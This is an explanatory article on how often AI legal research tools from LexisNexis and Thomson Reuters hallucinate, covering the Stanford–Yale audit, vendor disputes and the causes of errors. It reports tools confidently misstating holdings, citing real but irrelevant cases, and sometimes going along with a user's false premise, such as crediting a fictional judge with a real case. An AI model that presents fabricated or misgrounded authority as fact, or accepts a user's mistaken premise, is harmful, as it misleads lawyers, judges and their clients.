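# Hallucination Rates of AI Legal Research Tools and Whether Lawyers Catch the Errors

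## What do AI legal research tools do, and what counts as a hallucination in law?

AI legal research tools are commercial products that answer lawyers' questions, typed in ordinary English, with written answers that cite and link to cases, statutes and rules. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that have long dominated legal research in the United States, released such tools between October 2023 and January 2024. LexisNexis sells Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sells AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each product combines a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, with a search of the company's own legal database.

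Language models sometimes make false statements in fluent, confident prose, which computer scientists call hallucinations. In law, the best-known kind is a citation to a case that does not exist. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, count more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. But a tool can also cite a real case for something the court never decided. The error rates that researchers and vendors report depend heavily on whether they count this as a hallucination.

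### How a legal argument rests on authority

In the United States and other common law countries, much of the law consists of judges' past decisions. A lawyer who makes a claim about the law has to cite an authority, meaning a case, statute or rule that supports it. The part of a case that counts as law is the holding, which is what the court decided on the legal question before it. A written opinion also includes other material, such as summaries of each side's arguments, background remarks and sometimes a dissent by a judge who was outvoted. In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), for example, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The dissents, published with the decision, argue that it does not, and a careless reader could quote them as if they were the law.

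A holding becomes a precedent for later cases. Under *stare decisis* (Latin for standing by what has been decided), courts follow precedent, but whether a precedent binds a court depends on the level and location of the courts involved. In the federal system, district courts hold trials, 13 courts of appeals review their decisions, and the Supreme Court is above both. A Supreme Court holding on federal law binds all lower courts. A regional court of appeals binds only the district courts in its own region, or circuit, so the same federal statute can mean one thing in Ohio and another in California until the Supreme Court resolves the disagreement. States have their own courts and their own law.

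This makes jurisdiction, the territory and subject matter over which a court has authority, part of almost every research question. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put such questions to the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools. One asked whether, in the Sixth Circuit (which includes Ohio), the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult, so even an accurate summary of California precedent would be the wrong answer.

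A court can also overrule its own precedent. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), ending the constitutional protection of abortion that *Casey* had upheld. The text of *Casey* is still in every database, unchanged, so lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated it. The standard citators are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, from Westlaw. CourtListener, a large free database of opinions, lacks this information, as Liu and colleagues point out.

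A case citation has several parts, and any one of them can be wrong even if the others are right. In *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), the names identify the parties. "997 F.2d 762" is the reporter citation, which means the opinion starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter, second series. The number 767 is the pincite, the page that supports the lawyer's point. The parentheses give the court (the Tenth Circuit) and the year.

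### Why a language model can cite a case that does not exist

A language model responds to a prompt by producing a likely continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses probabilities learned from a huge body of writing and, on its own, does not look anything up. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model as essentially a probability distribution over tokens.

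That process handles some things much better than others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, separate regular patterns, such as grammar and spelling, from arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday. Their argument starts from the observation that any model which generates text can also serve as a classifier that sorts valid statements from false ones. They prove that, apart from small correction terms, its rate of false output is at least twice its error rate as a classifier. For spelling, the classifier does well. For a birthday missing from the training text there is no pattern to learn, and each true date has 364 false rivals. In a simplified setting they derive a second bound:

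hallucination rate ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This minimum applies to the first stage of training, and later stages reduce the problem. But most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who select models by their scores reward guessing.

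A legal citation mixes both kinds of content. Its form follows a fixed pattern: two names, a "v.", a number, an abbreviation, and another number. But the numbers are arbitrary, and most cases are discussed far less than *Brown v. Board of Education*, so a model can easily get the form right and the substance wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show a similar error in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, where they asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three answers, including "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", sounded like titles of computer science dissertations, but none was correct.

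In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) ran a legal version of this test on 21 models without search. They took legal questions from judicial opinions and asked the models for the authorities the court had cited. The best model scored 6.8 out of 100. When models did badly on tasks that required naming a case or citation, 20 of the 21 still gave a concrete authority more than 94% of the time. The scoring is harsh because a real, relevant case counts as a miss if the judge didn't cite it. The prompt also told the models to list authorities directly, which hardly encourages them to decline. When Chen and colleagues added an explicit instruction to admit uncertainty, the models fabricated less but did not find more of the right citations.

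### What retrieval adds

Vendors address hallucinations mainly with retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software first finds documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. Magesh and colleagues compare using RAG to taking an open-book exam instead of a closed-book one.

They illustrate it by asking in what year the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case. A model without retrieval can draw only on its training. Because *Brown* is so famous, the model will very probably give the correct year, 1954. For an obscure case, the same process can produce a realistic year that has no factual basis. Dahl and colleagues found this pattern in general-purpose models, which did better on prominent cases.

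With retrieval, the software first turns the lawyer's question into a searchable form, often an embedding, which is a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then searches the legal database and picks out a few documents, in this case the record for *Brown*. It filters them, extracts the useful passages, here the date of the decision, and adds those passages to the prompt along with the question. The model writes its answer from both, and the tool shows it with a link to the source so that the lawyer can check the answer.

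*Brown* is an easy case for the method because the whole answer is a number in a single record. Legal questions usually require several opinions and a judgment about which of them governs. Even with the right passage in the prompt, the model generates its answer token by token, and it may link to a real document that does not support the sentence next to the link. The model can also invent material despite retrieval. When Magesh and colleagues tested Westlaw's tool, one answer cited a nonexistent paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure as making certain deadlines jurisdictional.

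A tool that has nearly stopped inventing sources can still misdescribe them. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a study outside law, checked whether each cited source existed as described and, separately, whether its content supported the claim. On questions about academic research, web search cut bad references from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Unsupported content also fell, but only to 51.6% and 29.5%, respectively. Some of the remaining errors came from papers in PDF files that the models could not open, which should not be a problem for a company with its own database of opinions.

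### Correctness and groundedness

Magesh and colleagues therefore grade a legal answer on two dimensions, the first of which is correctness. An answer is correct if it is factually right and relevant to the question, even if it covers only part of the question. It is incorrect if it contains any factual inaccuracy. If the tool declines to answer or returns something irrelevant, they record a refusal.

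The second dimension, groundedness, applies only to correct answers. An answer is grounded if it cites relevant authority that supports its key propositions. It is misgrounded if it describes the cited authority incorrectly or cites a source that does not apply. It is ungrounded if its key propositions have no citation. An answer is a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded.

Their worked example is the question whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

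| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucination |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Does not apply | Hallucination |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Does not apply | Incomplete |

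The *Miranda* answer counts as a hallucination even though it states the law correctly and cites a real case. *Miranda* is about police warnings to suspects, so a lawyer who copied the answer into a brief would be wrongly telling a judge that the case established a right to marry. The answer with no citation is less useful than a good one, but it makes no false claim about a source, so Magesh and colleagues call it incomplete.

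An AI legal research tool can link to a real case and still misstate the law. When asked about abortion law after *Dobbs*, Lexis+ AI gave *Casey*'s "undue burden" test as the current standard. It linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned, but that case describes *Casey*, which is no longer law. If only invented sources count as hallucinations, this answer contains none, and some vendors' advertising makes sense only under that narrow definition. Magesh and colleagues object that the definition would also clear a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* after every question.

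The definition used by Magesh and colleagues also has drawbacks. A single false detail makes a long, otherwise sound answer count as a hallucination, and the category includes ordinary legal mistakes that other researchers would label differently. If the search step retrieves precedent from the wrong state and the model summarizes it faithfully, Magesh and colleagues call the result misgrounded, because the cited law does not govern the question. Fan and colleagues would call it a retrieval error rather than a hallucination. That distinction helps an engineer find the faulty component. But a lawyer has the wrong law either way, so the broader definition is better for judging a research tool.

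Studies also count different things. Magesh and colleagues counted answers, while Fan and colleagues counted individual claims for legal questions. Liu and colleagues counted citations in their tests of ChatGPT models, and looked only for cases that did not exist or whose names did not match. A tool with a 5% rate on one measure can therefore be worse than a tool with a 20% rate on another.

### Citation errors, from easiest to hardest to spot

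In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson also list five citation errors from real court filings. They explain that a database lookup can catch a non-existent case or a wrong case name, but catching the other errors requires access to the opinion itself. The list below ranks the errors roughly by how much work a human checker has to do.

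1. The case does not exist. In a Nevada federal case in 2025, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". A search finds no such case.

2. The name and the citation belong to different cases. A plaintiff's attorney in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with the Westlaw number 2019 WL 1396975. That number leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a decision of a federal court in New York. The lookup is just as quick, but the checker has to compare the names, since the number does bring up a real opinion.

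3. The pincite is wrong. People made this mistake long before chatbots: a brief in *Gametek v. Zynga* cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision when the passage was on page 68. The checker has to open the opinion at the right page, and free databases often lack the official page numbers. Judges care about this. One in Ohio warned that the court would disregard case citations without pincites.

4. The quotation is altered or invented. A plaintiff in Colorado attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* a quotation about the power of courts to police themselves and punish litigants who act in bad faith. The quoted passage does not appear in the decision. A text search exposes a wholesale invention quickly, sometimes faster than a wrong page number. A changed word or two is harder, because the passage is on the right page and means the right thing, and only a word-for-word comparison will show the difference.

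5. The holding is misstated. A defense attorney in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the proposition that a plaintiff must demonstrate the precise content and origin of defamatory statements. The case is real, but the opinion does not address how a complaint should identify the speaker's words. To discover that, someone has to read it and understand it.

One citation can contain several of these errors. Magesh and colleagues consider the subtler ones potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because catching them requires the user to open the source, read it, assess its authority and compare it with the tool's output.

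*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out legal tasks in several steps, classifies hallucinations differently. It covers fabricated and misapplied sources, but also errors about a source's rank, such as treating a lower authority as a higher one. Neither list has a separate entry for authority that is no longer valid. A brief that cited *Casey* with the right name, volume and page, quoted it exactly and described its holding accurately would pass all five checks above. A reader would have to use a citator or remember *Dobbs* to notice that the case is no longer law.

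## How often did commercial tools err when independent researchers tested them?

In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues, a team from Stanford and Yale, ran the first systematic test of commercial legal research tools. They put 202 legal questions to three tools and graded the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33%. The tools' makers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, both disputed the test. Thomson Reuters said the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in its own tests.

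### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, a legal AI company that Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'". Thomson Reuters said it avoids hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". According to Magesh and colleagues, none of the three offered clear evidence for these statements.

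It was also unclear what the companies meant by a hallucination. In a February 2024 podcast, Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) shows from the context that he was talking about made-up cases and statutes. But two months before the podcast, another Thomson Reuters executive had defined hallucinations much more broadly, as responses that "sound plausible but are completely false". A customer who knew of both statements could not have known which mistakes the company claimed to prevent.

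The LexisNexis promise covers only "linked" citations. Jeffrey Pfeifer, the company's chief product officer for legal products, told LawNext that a citation has no link if the software could not validate it against the company's database. A linked citation has therefore already passed a lookup, which shows little more than that the document exists.

Magesh and colleagues show that a citation can be "hallucination-free", in the sense that it leads to a real document, even when the answer gets nearly everything the user wanted to know wrong. They asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, with a citation that leads to a real decision by Judge Brinkema of a federal court in Virginia. The tool's summary named another judge, Ellis, whose earlier ruling was the subject of the appeal. The decision isn't notable either,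 since it is unpublished and only one other case has cited it.

Even the narrow promise may have had exceptions. Magesh and colleagues mention a user who reported in 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025. They do not say whether those citations had links.

### How the audit worked

The team preregistered the study on March 22, 2024, filing their questions with a public registry before running them. Preregistration prevents researchers from trying hundreds of questions and reporting only the ones a product answered badly. They disclose one exception, a question about abortion law that they had already tried. They also reworded a few questions during testing to draw out more factual answers, and they report that the hallucination rates stay substantially the same without those questions.

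The questions fall into four groups.

| Group | Questions | What they cover | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Legal doctrine, holdings, practice questions for the bar exam | Has a state court decided a prisoner's claim "on the merits" if it explained its refusal but never mentioned federal law? |
| Jurisdiction or time | 70 | Disagreements between circuits, overruled cases, new developments | When does the undue burden standard apply in abortion cases? |
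| False premise | 22 | Questions from a user who is mistaken about the law | Find a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Simple facts that need no interpretation | Who wrote the majority opinion in *Candela Laser v. Cynosure*? |

Twenty of the questions came from LegalBench, an academic test of legal reasoning, and another 20 from a bar exam preparation course. The team wrote or adapted the other 162. All 202 questions call for a written answer that cites legal authority, as a lawyer's question would, so the answers could not be graded against an answer key.

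The team pasted each question by hand into a new conversation because LexisNexis forbids automated access. They tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI between March 22 and April 22, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research between May 23 and 27. They also ran the questions on GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, without giving it access to documents. This comparison matters because the Westlaw tool appears to run on GPT-4.

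The researchers instructed GPT-4 to answer precisely, cite case law and not hedge "unless absolutely necessary", so that its answers would match the legal tools' in style. But this wording also discouraged GPT-4 from admitting ignorance, and Chen and colleagues later found that models fabricate less when the prompt invites them to say when they don't know. The audit may therefore make GPT-4 look somewhat worse, and retrieval somewhat better, than they would have with a more cautious prompt.

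One of three graders scored each answer for correctness and groundedness. A fourth, who had seen only the written instructions, then regraded a sample of 48 answers without knowing the first grades. The two sets of grades matched on 41 of the 48, or 85.4%. Since graders sometimes agree by luck, the team also reports Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 37%:

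kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.854 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.77

That level of agreement is good for a task like this, but two people with legal training and the same instructions still disagreed on one answer in seven.

When the team added the Westlaw results, they rechecked every answer they had graded as a hallucination, and the numbers hardly changed. The recheck could lower the vendors' hallucination rates but not raise them, because it could not find hallucinations missed in the first round of grading.

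### What the audit found

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three.

The published figures differ slightly. Magesh and colleagues give Westlaw's accuracy as 42% in one passage and 41% in another; the table uses 42%, which makes the row add up to 100%. For Ask Practical Law AI they give both 19% and 20%. *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary by the same researchers on the website of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), puts Westlaw's hallucination rate at "more than 34%". One percentage point is two answers out of 202, so these differences don't matter much.

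The last column matters more because it divides hallucinated answers by accurate and hallucinated answers combined, so failing to give a usable answer doesn't lower a tool's rate. For Ask Practical Law AI, that rate is 17 / (20 + 17), or 46%, more than twice the figure for Lexis+ AI. The two tools look equally reliable when hallucinations are measured as a share of all questions, mostly because Ask Practical Law AI so often failed to give a usable answer.

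This calculation leaves out refusals and correct answers without citations, since the audit counts both as incomplete. Magesh and colleagues made a similar comparison using only the questions that a tool directly answered. Lexis+ AI again did significantly better than the two Thomson Reuters tools, which were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4 when they answered. So the legal tools beat GPT-4 when all questions are counted, but only Lexis+ AI clearly beats it when the comparison is limited to direct answers.

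With 202 questions, luck also plays a part. If the questions were a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the usual 95% margin of error for Westlaw's rate would be:

1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 / 202) ≈ 0.065

The margin of error is 6.5 percentage points either way, so the rate for the whole pool could plausibly be from 26.5% to 39.5%. For Lexis+ AI the margin is about 5 points, or roughly 12% to 22%. The ranges do not overlap, so the difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance. The margins are much wider for smaller groups of questions, and can reach 21 points for the 22 false premise questions.

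Hallucinations occurred in every group of questions. They were slightly more common on questions about a particular place or time, but Magesh and colleagues stress that rates were also high for general research, which they regard as the typical use of these tools.

LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the researchers attribute Westlaw's much worse performance than Lexis+ AI partly to its longer answers. Excluding refusals, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A longer answer contains more claims, so there are more chances for one to be false.

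A rough calculation suggests that answer length explains only part of the gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. About 79% of Lexis+ AI's complete answers contained no hallucination. If it had made errors at the same rate per word but averaged 350 words per answer instead of 219, that share would have fallen to about 69% (0.79^(350/219)). Its hallucination rate would then have been 31%, still below Westlaw's 44%. Length explains Ask Practical Law AI's rate even less well, since that tool wrote the shortest answers and hallucinated about as often as Westlaw.

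The tools also gave some very good answers. One question assumed that employees have six years to sue over retaliation under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The question came from a 2010 Supreme Court case about an ambiguity in the statute, and Congress later amended the statute. Lexis+ AI explained that the premise was mistaken and cited the updated section. Magesh and colleagues conclude that such tools can be very useful as a first step in legal research, but not as the final authority.

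### The dispute over the Westlaw tool

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI but not with Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Ask Practical Law AI searches only a Thomson Reuters collection of practical guides, templates and checklists. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and Ask Practical Law AI on 18%. LexisNexis publicized the result in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, highlighting that its product gave accurate responses at "more than three times the rate" of Ask Practical Law AI.

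Critics quickly objected that this was the wrong comparison. *Problematic Stanford GenAI Study Takes Aim at Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis* (2024), from the legal technology news site Artificial Lawyer, quoted Greg Lambert, head of knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, on one of the study's examples. The researchers had asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. She had joined the majority, but the tool attributed her supposed dissent to her views on international copyright. Lambert put the same question to the Westlaw tool, which correctly answered that she did not dissent.

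That example came from a trial run before the team compiled its list of questions, so it didn't count towards the results. But Lambert was right on the broader point that the first version gave little evidence of how well Thomson Reuters could do with a full database of case law.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the study, told LawNext that the team had asked three times for access to the Westlaw tool without getting it. He saw this as an example of how badly the field lacks transparency and benchmarking. Thomson Reuters responded that Ask Practical Law AI is not intended for research on primary law (cases and statutes). Magesh and colleagues point out that the company markets the underlying collection as a way to get accurate answers quickly in all major practice areas. A lawyer who read that description might well have asked the tool many of the same questions.

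Thomson Reuters then gave the team access to the Westlaw tool, and within five days they ran all the questions on it, making the comparison that critics had asked for. The tool was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

LexisNexis also objected, even though its product performed best. Pfeifer told LawNext that the researchers had never contacted the company, that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate, and that the researchers had taken a "wider position" on what "hallucination" means. He also said that a new version of Lexis+ AI, released in late April 2024, addressed many of the problems. Magesh and colleagues accept that their results do not cover that version. When LexisNexis announced it, the company described its promise as "not perfection" but repeated that all linked citations were free of hallucinations.

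No one directly tested Casetext's promise that CoCounsel does not make up facts, and the audit's Westlaw figures can't settle the question because Thomson Reuters gave changing accounts of how the two tools were related. It told Artificial Lawyer first that the Westlaw tool "leverages innovation in Casetext", then that the tool included none of the technology in Casetext's CoCounsel, and finally that some of Casetext's innovations had reached it through a shared development platform.

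### Why Thomson Reuters reported 90% and the audit 42%

In the company's main reply, a post on a Thomson Reuters blog, Dahn welcomed the research but called the results surprising. The company had tested the Westlaw tool on hundreds of real legal research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. Accuracy in these tests was about 90%, "based on how our customers use it". Dahn said the gap arose because the researchers had included kinds of questions that the company rarely or never sees from customers.

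Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared Thomson Reuters's 90% accuracy figure with the audit's 42%. This exaggerates the disagreement, because the audit did not count the quarter of Westlaw's answers that were incomplete rather than false as accurate. Thomson Reuters describes its other 10% as answers with inaccuracies. If so, it is closer to compare that 10% with the audit's 33% hallucination rate.

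Thomson Reuters and the audit also graded answers differently. In a Q&A, Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024), the company said that it considers how helpful an answer is overall and how much harm an inaccuracy could do, and that inaccuracies often appear alongside the right answer. If a 350-word answer reaches the right conclusion but misdescribes one of its cases, the audit counts it as a hallucination, while a grader who looks at overall helpfulness might pass it. Passing it is reasonable if the lawyer only needs a starting point, but if the lawyer pastes the passage into a brief, the false sentence reaches the judge.

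Thomson Reuters had two lawyers grade every answer, which is arguably more careful than the audit's method, in which most answers had one grader. But the company chose the questions, appears from its account to have employed or selected the graders, and did not publish the answers. Magesh and colleagues have published a random half of their questions, with the tools' answers and their grades, and are keeping the other half for future tests. Anyone can regrade the published half by the company's standard and see how far the hallucination rate falls. Without the same material from Thomson Reuters, outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the grading and how much from the questions.

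In the same exchange, the company said that it had traditionally used "hallucination" to mean fabrication, and that it rarely saw fabrications in the Westlaw tool. But it conceded that language models "all hallucinate", even with retrieval.

Asked whether 90% was good enough, Thomson Reuters said it was not the end goal. If the figure is right and errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions has a 65% chance of getting at least one inaccurate answer (1 − 0.9^10).

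The company's defense therefore relies heavily on lawyers checking the answers. It argued that inaccuracies carry little risk when lawyers read the primary sources, and Dahn wrote that users can typically identify them quickly with the listed references and KeyCite. The audit cannot confirm or refute this because it graded answers and did not observe lawyers. But the Westlaw tool repeatedly stated propositions from overruled or reversed cases without citing those cases, which gives one reason for doubt. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was suppressing citations that KeyCite had flagged as bad law. If so, it was removing the references that would have led a careful reader to the problem.

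### What the questions represent

Artificial Lawyer raised a related complaint, that questions built on a false premise are designed to make a tool fail. Only 22 of the 202 questions were of this kind, and the tools were more accurate on them than on any other group. One reason may be that, for these questions alone, the graders also accepted a refusal as correct if the tool said it had found no relevant sources.

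Without the false premise questions, Westlaw's hallucination rate would still be at least about 25%. Its overall rate of 33% means about 67 hallucinated answers to 202 questions. Even if Westlaw had hallucinated on all 22 false premise questions, about 45 of its answers to the other 180 would be hallucinations.

Dahn's objection is harder to dismiss. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, reasoning that lawyers need research most where the law is unsettled or changing. They say their figure is not an unbiased estimate of how often lawyers get a hallucinated answer. Only the vendors know what lawyers actually ask, and those questions change as lawyers learn what the tools are good for. The study therefore does not show that Westlaw's tool misled lawyers on a third of their questions in 2024.

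The audit tested whether retrieval had solved the hallucination problem, as the advertising suggested, which did not require a representative sample of questions. A tool that avoids hallucinations should avoid them on hard questions too, particularly when its makers invite lawyers to ask whatever they like. An unusual choice of questions could explain some of the difference between 33% and 10%, but probably not all of it, because hallucination rates were high on general research questions.

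The results also cover only three products during one period. The audit left out two competitors, Harvey and Vincent AI, which were even harder for researchers to access. The same question can produce a different answer on a second try, and the answers from Lexis+ AI changed noticeably during the study. Since researchers can test such a tool only by typing questions into the vendor's own website, a company could fix the particular errors they find without fixing the cause. This is one reason the team keeps half its questions private.

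LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on a legal research site, notes that LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and that Westlaw's CoCounsel, which reuses the name of the old Casetext assistant, followed in August 2025. The article advises caution in applying the 2024 results to current tools. It also quotes a blog, Legal AI World, which says the vendors responded to the audit by disputing its methods and citing unpublished internal data.

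## Why does a tool connected to real case law still get the law wrong?

To answer a legal question from a database, a tool has to find the right documents, read them correctly and recognize when they do not contain the answer. The three products in the 2024 audit sometimes failed at each step. They list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with the hallucinated answers and infer what had gone wrong. The researchers describe four causes, and the table gives the share of each tool's hallucinated answers to which each cause contributed.

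| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval: the search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority: the source does not govern the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error: the model misread or misused the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy: the model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

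The columns can add up to more than 100% because a wrong answer can have several causes. The labels also involve some guesswork, because the products show which documents they retrieved but not which passages reached the model. An outsider often can't tell whether the model failed to use a crucial sentence or never received it.

Multiplying these shares by the hallucination rates shows that naive retrieval contributed to a hallucination on about 8% of all questions for Lexis+ AI (47% of 17%) and 7% for Westlaw's tool (20% of 33%). Reasoning errors contributed to one on about 5% of questions for Lexis+ AI and 20% for Westlaw's tool. Bad searches therefore led to errors about equally often in the two products. Nearly all of the gap between them came from what the model did with the documents, so a better search would not have closed it. Westlaw's longer answers gave it more chances to make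 mistakes.

### Similar words, different law

Search software usually ranks documents by how closely their text resembles the question, which is a crude test of legal relevance. For one audit question, Lexis+ AI had to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns criminal defendants who were mistaken about the facts. It relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated legal term.

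Sometimes the question does not name the legal issue. A bar exam question described a wrongful death suit after a plane crash and asked whether the court should grant the airline's motion to dismiss, but the real issue was negligence. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, probably because it searched before identifying the issue. Lawyers learn to identify the issue before looking for the rule, so a good search requires some legal analysis.

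A legal database holds the law of many jurisdictions, including some rules that courts have since abandoned, so even a document on the right subject may not apply. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about certain deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, it described a case about deadlines in the Tax Court. They point out that general tests of RAG often assume every document in the database is true and applicable.

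In another answer, Lexis+ AI cited only relevant sources but gave them the wrong weight. The question was what an employee in the Eleventh Circuit must prove about the employer's motive when claiming retaliation for taking family or medical leave. The tool replied that the circuit had not definitively ruled. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen*, the most recent controlling decision, but weighed it against older rulings from lower courts. A filter for court and date could prevent some mistakes of this kind. It would not help with a general rule and its exception, because both can come from the right court and year.

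Some legal questions have no settled answer. If a question is new, the database may contain no document that resolves it, but a search that ranks by similarity can still return the closest match.

That is probably why Lexis+ AI credited the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten with a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. The researchers suspect that the judge's name and the order in that case have similar embeddings, because the order uses the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words and has a plaintiff named William Luther.

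The model then had to answer a question based on the premise that Wilgarten existed, using a document that never mentioned him. It should have replied that it could find no such judge, but it named him as the author of the order.

The tools rarely accepted false premises in this way, as their low sycophancy rates show. When the researchers asked for a case showing that government negligence can violate the right to due process, Lexis+ AI replied that only intentional interference can, and cited case law. The difference may come from the database, where many opinions explain the limits of due process but probably none states that Judge Wilgarten does not exist.

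### The right case, read wrongly

*Robers v. United States* (2014) concerned a man who had obtained mortgage loans by fraud. The banks took the houses and later sold them in a falling market. Federal law required Robers to repay what the banks had lost, minus the value of "any part" of the property that they got back. He argued that the banks had recovered part of their property when they took the houses.

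According to Westlaw's tool, the Supreme Court held in *Robers* that receiving the collateral counts as a return of part of the loan money. The Court held the opposite. The "property" was the money the banks had lent, so only money from selling the houses reduced the debt. Suppose a bank lends $300,000, takes a house worth $250,000 and sells it for $200,000. Ignoring other costs, the borrower would owe $100,000 under the actual ruling, but only $50,000 under the tool's account of it.

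The tool had found a real case on the right subject, so checking that the case existed in a database would not have revealed the error. The tool's statement closely resembles the argument that Robers made and lost. An opinion has to describe a losing argument to reject it, and one plausible explanation is that the tool repeated that description as if it were the court's ruling.

Appeals can lead to the same mistake, because an appellate opinion also describes the decision under review. In *Doo v. Packwood*, a California appeals court reversed a trial court's refusal to enforce a ban on running a grocery store in a building, but Westlaw's tool reported the trial court's decision as the outcome of the case. In *Chizmar v. Mackie*, the Supreme Court of Alaska reversed a ruling about emotional harm from a misdiagnosis, but the tool attributed that ruling to the Alaska court.

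The tool also presented parties' statements and arguments as court rulings. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute over virtual property in the online world Second Life, it attributed to the court a recognition of users' full intellectual property rights in their digital content. The passage it cited describes an announcement by Linden, the company being sued, that it would recognize those rights. In another answer, the tool reported that a court had found a federal sentencing statute unconstitutional, when the Tenth Circuit had rejected the defendant's argument that it was.

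Other answers got the ranking of courts wrong. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a U.S. Supreme Court decision on federal law. No state court has that power, and the Nebraska opinion does not cite *Millbrook*. In a subtler error, another answer presented a ruling by a panel of Ninth Circuit judges as the Ninth Circuit's holding, although a larger group of the court's judges had overruled the panel.

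Such a mistake can survive a careful check. For example, the California Supreme Court ruled in *In re Arturo D.* that when a driver could not produce identification, police could search parts of the car for it without a warrant. The court overruled that decision in *People v. Lopez*, but Lexis+ AI presented the *Arturo D.* rule as current law and cited *Lopez* as support.

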